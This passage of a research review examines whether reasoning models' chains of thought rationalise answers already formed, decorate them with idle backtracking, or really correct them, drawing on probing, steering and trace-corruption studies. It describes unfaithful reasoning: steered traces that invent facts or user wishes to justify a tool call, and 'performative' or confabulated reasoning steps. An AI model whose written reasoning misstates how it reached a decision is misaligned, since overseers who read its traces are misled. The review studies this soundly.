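The result in the last column of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the strong form of the view. GPT-5 made small edits to a model's own correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it, and the model then had to answer. This changed 52–78% of answers on anachronisms, even though the probe could read the early answer almost perfectly on that task and the models could usually reach it with no reasoning.

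Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but defeasible, meaning that later text can override them. That description is reasonable, but it counts against their own limited-compute argument, which predicts that confident models discount contrary reasoning. This discounting should have been easiest to see on anachronisms. On social acceptability, where the probe did as well as it did on anachronisms, only 10–38% of answers changed, so a probe's success in reading an answer early is weak evidence of how likely contrary reasoning is to change it.

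### The reasoning-model result

Cox and colleagues repeated the probing and steering on one reasoning model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b. The probe did considerably worse than on the chat models except on anachronisms, where its AUC was still above 0.9. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms. They suggest that the trace largely determines the answer in a reasoning model, because reinforcement learning rewards traces that lead to right answers.

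The steering may instead have been too weak or of the wrong kind. Gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left this model out of their steering experiments because they thought its design needed a different technique. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may not be enough to control reasoning models.

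The steering may also have moved the early answer, with the model then reasoning its way back. Counting final answers can't separate this from a case where the early answer never moved. Extra backtracking in the steered traces might be a sign of recovery, though it could have other causes. Forcing an answer at the very start of the steered trace and again at the end would help tell these cases apart.

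This kind of steering does sometimes work on reasoning models. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool. Their probes predicted the decision before the first token of the trace, with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. They then built a steering direction by subtracting means, as Cox and colleagues did. At full strength, it changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they steered towards or away from calling the tool. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

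Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with its thinking mode on. On one benchmark, steering toward a tool call changed 62% of decisions with thinking and 29% without. If traces generally repaired the effects of steering, thinking should have made the model harder to steer. However, steering acted on every token, so longer traces also received more of it.

Many of the steered traces read as rationalisation. In one, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. When it is steered, its trace mentions the same problem, then concludes that the right action is to set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models classify such changes. On one benchmark, the two judges agreed on the category for 58 of Qwen3-4B's switches to a tool call, and they classified 53 of those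 as inventing facts, settings or user wishes. The judges were told which way the steering pushed, which may have biased their labels.

The text looked quite different when steering pushed GLM-Z1-9B away from tool calls on the other benchmark. In 24 of the 39 changed decisions on which the judges agreed, the trace first argued for one action and then shifted to another. A reader would probably take that for a change of mind. So when steering changes a decision, the trace can contain visible reconsideration as well as one-sided argument.

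### Decisions that the prompt nearly settles

It is often clear from a request whether to call a tool, and also whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied refusals in four open reasoning models, again including gpt-oss-20b. A probe on the activations at the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse or comply, with an AUC of 0.84–0.95. The identity of that token predicted almost nothing. The probe result held for gpt-oss-20b too, so its early activations can carry a decision even though Cox and colleagues could rarely read its answers there.

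Ri and colleagues also measured how much the rest of the trace matters. They cut each trace at several points, sampled eight final responses from each cut, and computed

$$\text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\left[4q(1-q)\right],$$

where $q$ is the share of the eight responses that refuse. The value is 1 if the responses from each cut split evenly and 0 if they all agree. After the first 20% of the trace it was already below 0.2, roughly what a steady 95-to-5 split would give. Switching thinking off altogether left the majority decision unchanged on 70–97% of prompts.

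The traces nevertheless contain passages that lean toward refusing and then toward complying, or the reverse. About 74% of these occurred when at least 95% of the sampled responses already went one way. This gives reason to doubt that the agent that writes "wait, I don't have permission for that" before leaving the logs alone is really correcting itself. Ri and colleagues fairly note that some requests are clear enough for a model to judge at once, and that deciding early on those is not a fault.

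### When the answer settles during the trace

Results differ for questions that need calculation. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced four Qwen3 models, and gpt-oss-20b at two effort settings, to answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of it. The headline figures are averages over four kinds of task for Qwen3-4B. The forced answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

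That average combines very different rates for different tasks. Across the six model settings, the choice of tool never changed in 87–99% of traces, and the answer to a multiple-choice question never changed in 50–68%. For questions with a numerical answer, the figure was only 8–31%. Gpt-oss-20b was at the low end of that range, changing its numerical answer at least once in 90–92% of traces. Skipping the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 points on numerical ones.

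Some of the changes are noise. Wang and Zhu found that when a model's reasoning is cut off early and it is forced to answer, it often gives an intermediate result. Datta and colleagues saw many answers change for a sentence or two and then change back, so they did a second count that included a new answer only if it lasted for several sentences. This reduced gpt-oss-20b's average from about 13 changes per numerical question to between two and three, but the answer still changed at least once in over 85% of traces.

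The title's claim therefore holds for tool choices and for perhaps half of the multiple-choice questions. On numerical problems the models usually settle on an answer during the trace, so the text before that point can't be a defence of an answer they already had. But 25–51% of the tokens on those problems came after the last change of answer. This is the same stretch of text that follows Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundary, and it may contribute nothing to the answer even where the earlier reasoning did.

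### Comparing internal commitment with the written answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares internal commitment to an answer with commitment in the text at each reasoning step, in nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. It uses the logit lens, which converts the activations of intermediate layers directly into next-token probabilities, and treats the model as internally committed once the right answer's probability exceeds 0.3. The model counts as committed in the text once the right answer has appeared there. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6% depending on the model and benchmark.

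The study sorts the mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0% of about 168,000 detections, is "confabulated" continuation, in which the model goes on writing while the internal measure barely changes. The label describes this pattern over time and, unlike Cox and colleagues' use of the word, doesn't imply that anything the model writes is false. The study explicitly leaves open whether such steps do some work that the measure misses.

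The best evidence that these steps do little comes from experiments that edited the traces. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps with other material left accuracy almost unchanged. A further check found that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but this adds less than it seems to, because the method identifies the steps by a lack of change.

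There are also reasons to doubt that the 58% consists of models rationalising an answer they had already reached. The internal measure tracks only the right answer, so it can't detect commitment to a wrong one. And 85% of the confabulated detections occurred without "premature convergence", the study's term for a model settling on an answer at least two steps before stating it. If models typically settled early and then concealed this with further reasoning, confabulation and premature convergence should appear together much more often.

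Reasoning training also seems to reduce the pattern, at least in the largest models compared. Confabulated detections fell from 57.6% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 37.4% in the version trained on R1's output, the lowest share of any model in the study. At 7 billion parameters, the share rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.9%. In the five models tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning tended to improve accuracy most on the benchmarks where internal and written commitment agreed least. One planning benchmark accounts for much of that correlation, but the correlation is still a reason not to treat poor agreement as a sign that the reasoning was useless.

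### What a probe reads in the middle of a trace

Readings taken during a trace can make a model appear to have decided on an answer when it is only about to name a candidate. A model that is comparing candidates writes their names, and just before it writes one, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. The logit lens is particularly prone to this error because it measures the tendency to write a given token. Cox and colleagues' probe largely avoids the problem.

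Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer, both at the same positions. On an artificial reasoning task, they applied the probes to Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time. The second was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing, although the model went on to answer correctly in every case they analysed.

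They then ran a version closer to the reasoning-model studies, using Qwen3-8B with thinking on and general-knowledge multiple-choice questions. This time the result reversed, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next option to be mentioned. It was already readable before the trace mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in too many ways to say what caused the reversal. Early answers therefore exist in at least one reasoning model, but a probe result from the middle of a trace needs this control before it counts as evidence of one.

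A model can also be able to give an answer early without having settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes models that often gave the right answer straight from the prompt, became less able to give it partway through the trace, and settled on it only near the end. If they had been measured only at the start and end, they would have seemed to hold the answer throughout.

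### Wrong answers that survive the trace

Rationalising a correct early answer and confirming it through a real check both end in the same final answer. The outcomes should differ when the early answer is wrong, because a real check should sometimes catch the mistake.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which one open model was asked one everyday question where driving was correct but walking was tempting. Over 210 runs, the model chose to walk 194 times and to drive 10 times, so 95% of its commitments were wrong. Nine of the 10 correct commitments came with extended thinking, but thinking improved the results by only about 5 points. When the answer format required the model to state the action early, every commitment was wrong. A single trick question can't show how common this is, but it does show that a model can reason at length and still settle on a wrong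 first impression.

Datta and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, suggest that rationalisation isn't confined to trick questions. The forced answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, yet the model got only 5.2% of the questions right. Even if every right answer was among the unchanging ones, at least 34% of the traces began with a wrong answer and kept it after every sentence. Some of these may be rationalisation. In others the model may have tried to solve the problem, failed, and been left with its original guess, which would produce the same series of forced answers.

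## The view that later backtracking is decoration

Models often keep writing long after they have worked out an answer. On the decoration view, the doubts and re-checking in this later text have no effect on the answer. Unlike the rationalisation view, the decoration view allows that the earlier reasoning was real, and that the model may have needed every step of it to reach the answer.

### Where the answer settles

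Scalena and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B on four datasets: MATH-500 (500 competition-style mathematics problems), the 2025 AIME, ZebraLogic (multi-step logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). For a trace of $n$ sentences, they forced an answer before the first sentence and after each one, which gave $n+1$ confidence values, from $p_0$ with no reasoning to $p_n$ with all of it. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

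Suppose the values for a five-sentence trace are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.94. The third sentence raises confidence by 0.62 and no other sentence raises it by more than 0.05, so the third sentence is the boundary and the last two are the tail.

Real traces often look like this. In 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces, the largest jump was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually arrives in one sentence rather than gradually. The boundary came after only 13–23% of the tokens in gemma-4's traces, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. In every trace, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between $p_0$ and $p_n$. Wang and Zhu found that answers forced before the jump are often intermediate results, so on mathematics problems the jump probably marks the end of the calculation, and checking would naturally follow it.

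A sentence's wording doesn't show whether it comes before or after the boundary. Scalena and colleagues found sentences that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" about equally often on both sides. Before the boundary, though, the forced answer sometimes changed from one confident guess to another. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with at least one such interim guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). So the study supports the decoration view only for backtracking after the boundary.

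### A boundary located in hindsight

The claim about the tail is partly circular because nobody can calculate the boundary until the trace is complete. If a late "wait" leads the model to a new answer, the largest jump in confidence may come at that point, which would move the boundary there and exclude the correction from the tail.

How circular the claim is depends on what $p_i$ measures, which the paper defines inconsistently. The main text defines $p_i$ as the model's confidence in the answer it would give at the cut. A confident wrong answer could then produce the largest jump, and a later switch to the right one would count against the claim. An appendix instead defines $p_i$ as the probability of the first token of the *final* answer. Under that definition, the switch would usually be the largest jump, so late corrections would almost never appear in the tail.

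The choice of traces also matters. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. The second rule should remove nearly all traces that end in a wrong answer, including any where late backtracking replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Traces that end in a wrong answer may also have the most late backtracking. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on AIME problems and found that early, isolated repairs were often compatible with a right answer, while wrong traces more often had serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late.

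Scalena and colleagues also dropped traces where two different answers began with the same token, because their confidence measure can't distinguish them. This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of gemma-4's AIME traces.

Defenders of the decoration view have a good reply about easy questions. If a model can answer a question without reasoning, its answer has settled before the first sentence of the trace, so including such questions would lengthen the part that comes after the answer settles. This reply doesn't cover traces that end in a wrong answer.

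Defenders of this view can also answer the objection that an answer can be identified as final only in hindsight. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to distinguish interim guesses from final answers, using only the activations up to the current sentence. On MATH-500, the probes fired at the boundary between interim and final answers, or within two sentences of it, in 92% of gpt-oss-20b traces and 98% of Qwen3-14B traces, but in only 62% of gemma-4 traces. The activations evidently contain some information about whether an answer is final while the model is still writing. But when gpt-oss-20b stopped reasoning wherever the probe fired, its accuracy on ZebraLogic fell from 97% to 86%, and it used only 6% fewer tokens. The probe probably classified some confident interim answers as final.

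*First Try Matters* avoids hindsight by starting from the first answer in each trace. It covers eight reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces per model. The text after the first answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 points. That is a small gain for so much text, but most first answers need no correcting. If 80% of first answers were right, a net gain of three points would be equivalent to fixing 15% of the wrong ones.

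### Corrupting the tail

Scalena and colleagues also tested the text on each side of the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. They picked a fixed share of the numbers at random, shifted each by up to five, and then forced the model to answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed numbers only after the boundary.

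| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer survives corruption before the boundary | Answer survives corruption after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. The model could still read the intact derivation when the tail was corrupt, but it had no intact text to use when the derivation was corrupt, because the tail was missing. A fairer test would corrupt the derivation and keep an intact tail, since the model might recover if the tail worked the answer out again.

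As the last figure in the table shows, corrupting half the numbers in the tail changed 28% of the answers, so the model must still use the tail when it answers. This also fits poorly with Scalena and colleagues' description of the tail as "epiphenomenal", meaning a by-product with no effects of its own.

The best defence of this view is that false text can mislead a model even where true text adds nothing. The tail tends to repeat the answer, and corruption changes some of those repetitions. Deleting the tail tests whether the original text helped, and deletion left the answer the same in every trace that Scalena and colleagues kept. This is a fair defence of the claim that the tail is redundant, but it doesn't show that the tail is inert, because a tail with a different number in it could have changed the answer. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the tail is useless, and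 suggest that it might help calibrate the model's confidence or support later turns of a conversation.

### A check can be real and change nothing

Most of the evidence that later backtracking is decoration consists of cases where the model kept its answer. But a check that finds no error should also leave the answer unchanged.

Suppose a model's answers are right 95% of the time, and its check flags 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 2% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the check flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 19 of the 950 right ones. The other 941 checks, or 94%, change nothing. A purely decorative check would change nothing 100% of the time, so the two are hard to tell apart by counting changes. They differ greatly in discrimination (the flag rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones), which is 78 percentage points for the real check and zero for the decorative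 one.

The published counts are compatible with either view. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, separated "rechecks", which verify an earlier result, from "rethinks", which change the approach. Across four models and four mathematics benchmarks, 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. They then built a system that detects the start of a recheck, looks up how similar ones turned out, and tells the model to move on if those rarely found an error. This saved up to 20.3% of tokens with about the same accuracy. Many rechecks can therefore be skipped, at least when there is a record of past rechecks to consult, which the model writing the trace did not have.

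A low rate of change can be misleading, as an experiment outside reasoning traces shows. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), models answered a question, then answered it again while shown an earlier answer and advice. When shown their own answer, which was right in every case, they changed it 8.8% of the time. When the experimenters replaced it with a wrong answer, the models changed it 74.5% of the time. From the first figure alone, a reader might have concluded that the models were copying their earlier answer without considering the question.

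The same test for a reasoning trace is to damage the earlier steps and see whether a later check rescues the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, did this one step at a time. For each step they made a corrupted version by changing its numbers slightly, and measured how much the swap lowered the probability of the model's original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, which gives a difference $N$, and once with the earlier steps corrupted too, which gives $S$. Their "true-thinking score" is the average size of the two:

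$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right).$$

$N$ shows whether the model needs the step when the earlier steps are intact. $S$ shows whether the step can support the answer when they are corrupt. Suppose corrupting a check lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.98 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.70 to 0.10 when they are corrupt. Then $N$ is 0.01, $S$ is 0.60 and the score is about 0.31. Cutting the trace before this check would have made it look worthless, although it supports the answer when the earlier steps are corrupt.

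Zhao and colleagues found that some self-checks affect the answer and others don't. In one example, a correct self-check leads the model to the right answer after they corrupt the earlier numbers. In another, the model writes an equally correct check but doesn't use it, and gives the wrong answer. Steps with almost no effect (a score of 0.005 or less) make up over 30% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces on mathematics problems and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B's. Most of these steps are ordinary calculations, so backtracking isn't the only kind of step that can have little effect.

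Later steps scored higher on average than earlier ones, the opposite of what one would expect if late text were decoration. This may be because late steps often state the answer, which helps the model recover it. Scalena and colleagues also distrust this kind of test because the result depends on how the model interprets altered text, so they prefer cutting. But cutting can't reveal a backup, so the two methods test different things.

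Steering suggests why a model ignores a correct check. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then added it at the tokens of correct but low-scoring checks, in cases where the model had still answered wrongly. At the most effective layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. In those cases, the written check contained what the model needed, but something in the activations had kept the model from using it.

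Defenders can accept that some checks are real but doubt that they are worth much, because the model is checking for its own mistakes. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares models' answers without reasoning to their answers after full reasoning. When the first answer was wrong, the models often repeated it after full reasoning. The study also had Qwen3-8B choose between its two answers when they disagreed and exactly one was right. On MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require several steps of inference, the model picked the later answer 97.7% of the time. It never picked the earlier answer when that one was right, so its choices were very weak evidence of which answer was correct.

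This reply is weaker when a check brings in new information. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers identified the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the state of the machine at that point, and ran the official test on it, so they could compare the agent's own verdict with the test result.

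The agents' checks flagged 61.4% of wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of right ones, which puts discrimination at 50 points or more. The agents then repaired about half of the errors they found. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the last, far more than the few points in *First Try Matters*. The agents could run their programs and read the error messages, so these figures don't show that a model can correct its algebra as well by re-reading it. They do show that the decoration view can hold only for reasoning without outside feedback. Even with that feedback, only 51.5% of the solutions that passed a check were right, because so many of the first solutions were wrong and the checks passed nearly four in ten of those.

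### Removing the signal for backtracking

These experiments all leave the model's tendency to backtrack intact. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports an experiment that weakened this tendency by removing an internal signal that drives the model to interrupt itself. The models backtracked roughly half as often but were right as often as before. This held for several model families, on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. The paper concludes that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

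On one model, the paper also maps the circuit behind the interruption. A gate combines signals from a sensor and an evaluator, which tracks whether the reasoning so far is correct. The gate then drives an actuator, which produces the interrupting word. The base model already has the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning adds only the gate. The gate is spread over many directions in the activations, so steering along a few of them doesn't reproduce it. It also combines its inputs differently in different domains, and a preregistered framework correctly predicted the gate's sign in every domain tested.

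Earlier work on another model is consistent with this account. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that makes the reasoning version backtrack but doesn't have that effect on the base version. The reasoning version was trained on R1's traces, without reinforcement learning of its own, so reinforcement learning evidently isn't needed to connect parts already present in the base model.

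*Backtracking is Decorative* also stresses that the decision to interrupt comes before the interrupting word. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* provides independent evidence for this, since its probes could predict backtracking one step ahead. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of the other steps, they caught up to 47% of cases. But early signs of a "wait" are only weak evidence that backtracking is decoration, because a useful "wait" would have them too. The decoration view depends on whether the text *after* "wait" changes anything.

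The evaluator is harder to reconcile with the paper's title. If the evaluator's reading of whether the reasoning is correct helps trigger backtracking, then backtracking carries information about errors. Kou and colleagues' results also suggest this, since "wait" became more frequent after an inserted mistake. A model could still react to its errors without becoming more accurate if it rarely repaired them, and Luo and colleagues found such a gap between detecting and repairing errors.

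An obvious objection to the removal experiment is that the half of the backtracking that remained may have been the useful half. Without the removed signal, the model might backtrack only when there is strong evidence of an error. The experiment would then have removed mostly backtracking that wasn't useful.

Defenders can reply that this requires a coincidence. If the removal hit useful and useless backtracking alike, accuracy should have dropped by about half of whatever backtracking contributes. The reply is reasonable, but the expected drop is small. *First Try Matters* suggests that everything after the first answer adds 1.4–3.5 points, so losing half of it would lower accuracy by 0.7–1.75 points. Suppose a model is right about 70% of the time and answers 500 questions once with the signal and once without. If the two runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference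 is nearly six points either way. "Unchanged" accuracy in a test of that size would rule out a large contribution from backtracking, but not the small one that other work has measured.

Accuracy can also stay the same without backtracking because the lost corrections and prevented mistakes cancel out. Ruling this out would require checking whether the model still answers correctly on the questions where backtracking originally fixed a mistake.

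The broader claim, that reinforcement learning improves accuracy by some means other than backtracking, has better support. Under Kou and colleagues' recipe, a model stopped writing "wait" entirely while its accuracy rose. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* compares a small base model with a stronger reasoning model, word by word. About 8% of the words account for most of the reasoning model's advantage, and they tend to come very early in the answer, where the model is choosing an approach.

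*First Try Matters* suggests how traces full of re-checking could be useful for training even if the re-checking itself corrects little. The researchers fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces cut at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth statement of the answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3 points.

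*BODHI* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. It put models into dead ends, where they could reach the goal only by undoing the last move. Models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely to undo it than models trained only on another model's traces. They also recovered more often after the experimenters added an irrelevant step to a mathematical solution, and the advantage was largest for Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning seems to improve the ability to back out of a bad position, but that is different from reopening a settled answer. The models that Cheng and colleagues studied seldom replaced an answer once they had settled on it.

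### Do changes of strategy help?

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether traces are more often correct when the model changes its strategy. They trained small models on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. GPT-4o labelled the changes of strategy, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels. For their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a change were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one.

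That comparison looks damning, but most of it comes from mixing the three tasks.

| Task | Traces with a change of strategy | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of all the changes of strategy came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a change. Traces with a change were right less often only in mathematics, where the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8 after d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the problem and the sampling temperature. In crosswords, traces with a change were right more often, but the same adjustment left a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

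The remaining gap in mathematics may arise because a model has more reason to change strategy when an attempt has gone wrong, and such an attempt may fail anyway. The gap therefore doesn't show that changing strategy does harm. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro themselves call the changes symptoms of unstable reasoning, and a symptom can accompany failure without causing it. Late clusters of backtracking likewise accompany wrong answers in Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's data.

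They also tested a much stricter definition of an "Aha!" moment. It requires that the model consistently failed the problem at earlier stages of training, seldom changed strategy on it then, and now does better on attempts with a change than on attempts overall. Only 1.79% of samples met all the conditions. Changes of strategy also didn't become reliably helpful when the model was uncertain. In mathematics, among the fifth of traces with the highest entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), those with a change were still 7.4 points less accurate, although that gap was no longer statistically reliable after adjustment.

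The study covers changes of strategy at any point in a trace, so abandoning a bad approach before reaching any answer counts the same as reopening a finished problem. This makes it good evidence against treating every "Aha!" as insight, but only indirect evidence about doubts raised after an answer has settled.

One of the paper's experiments even supports reconsidering. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model a second time with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains where the model had been most uncertain. The second query turned 50,574 wrong answers right and 23,500 right answers wrong, which is about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. Still, a plain second attempt with the same prompt would on average have scored no better than the first,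 so the instruction to reconsider improved accuracy, which the model's own changes of strategy had not reliably done.

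## The view that backtracking is real correction

On the correction view, a model writes "wait" because it hasn't yet settled on an answer, and the text that follows helps it settle. If so, models should backtrack more when they are unsure, and the answer that a probe reads from their activations should change at about the time they backtrack. Backtracking should also turn more wrong answers right than right answers wrong. There is fairly good evidence that models backtrack more when they are unsure. The evidence on timing is mixed, and the rate at which models correct wrong reasoning varies widely between models and tasks.

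### Hard questions leave the answer open for longer

Boppana and colleagues tested two open models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of scientific reasoning. At successive points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer with a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by having another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. This text monitor could output "N/A" if the trace hadn't yet indicated an answer.

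Probes that read a single token did little better than guessing (about 32% accuracy, against 25%), so Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which combine all the tokens so far. If $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe computes

$$z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t W_v h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{w_q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{w_q \cdot h_s}}.$$

The probes have two trained parameters, $w_q$, which determines each token's weight $a_t$, and $W_v$, which turns activations into a score for each option. The best probe predicted the final answer on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over whole traces.

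On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On R1's GPQA-Diamond traces, all three began near chance and improved at a similar pace. Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a "performativity rate", the average difference between the slope of the probe's or forced answers' accuracy curve and the slope of the monitor's.

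| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between hard and easy questions is very sharp for R1, but for gpt-oss-120b the rate on hard questions is still about half the rate on easy ones. A rate near zero doesn't mean that the text leaves nothing out, because the probe can remain more accurate than the monitor by a constant margin while both improve at the same speed.

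How difficult a question is depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The small model had to work out questions that R1 could answer from memory. This matters for the correction view because backtracking can only help decide an answer that is still open, and R1's answers to easy questions were often already settled.

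### Models backtrack about twice as often when unsure

To test whether doubt in the text coincides with uncertainty inside the model, Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label each paragraph of R1's MMLU-Redux traces as a backtrack, a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or none of these. They then selected the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout.

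| Events per paragraph | Confident throughout | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

The correction view predicts a higher rate in the less confident traces, and the rate there is 2.25 times as high, even after allowing for trace length. But the paper's abstract makes a much stronger claim, that such events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. If the two groups of traces had the same average length, about 24% of the events would fall in the confident group. Even if the confident traces were half as long as the others, the figure would be about 13%.

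The table also doesn't measure shifts in belief. A trace in which the probe's confidence rose smoothly from 85% to 99% would count among the "other" traces, although the model never changed its answer. A habit of writing "wait" could explain the events in the confident traces, which occur at a rate of 0.020. If it explains all of them and is equally strong in the other traces, it accounts for 0.020 of the 0.045 there, and uncertainty accounts for at most the remaining 0.025, or 56%. The habit might be weaker than that, because a well-calibrated confidence of 90% still leaves some room for reasonable doubt.

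Question difficulty could also produce the pattern without any correction. Hard questions make a model less confident, and the model may have learned from its training data that worked solutions to hard questions contain more backtracking. Steering gives more direct evidence that uncertainty plays a part. When Cheng and colleagues changed a model's internal confidence, the number of answers it proposed also changed.

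### Doubts in the text and changes inside the model

If backtracking helps decide the answer, the probe's reading should change near the passages where the model backtracks. This happens in one of R1's traces, where the question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. The line uses `print` without parentheses, which works in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3. R1 first favours option B, the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in B reaches 90% after R1 has gone through the options. In the 38th paragraph, R1 brings up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe move to option C.

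The text of another trace looks similar, but the model's internal activity differs. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer is above 90% before the trace begins and doesn't change.

Boppana and colleagues then tested across all their traces whether a doubt was more likely in the ten paragraphs after a shift than in stretches without one, and whether a shift was more likely after a doubt. They defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one paragraph to the next.

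In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, where the pattern should be clearest if the correction view is right. Shifts were hardly more common after a doubt on either benchmark. In gpt-oss-120b, doubts seemed to come before shifts instead. Changing the window or the threshold altered these results considerably. In their summary, Boppana and colleagues write that inflections "don't track belief shifts locally".

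The order matters because a doubt written before the shift may have caused it, while one written afterward may only describe it. R1's doubts seem more likely to come after the shift and gpt-oss-120b's before it, but neither result is stable enough to rely on. The test may also be too coarse, since a model can doubt an intermediate step without its final answer moving by 20 points, and a ten-paragraph window can pair a doubt with an unrelated shift.

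### Recovering from a weaker model's mistakes

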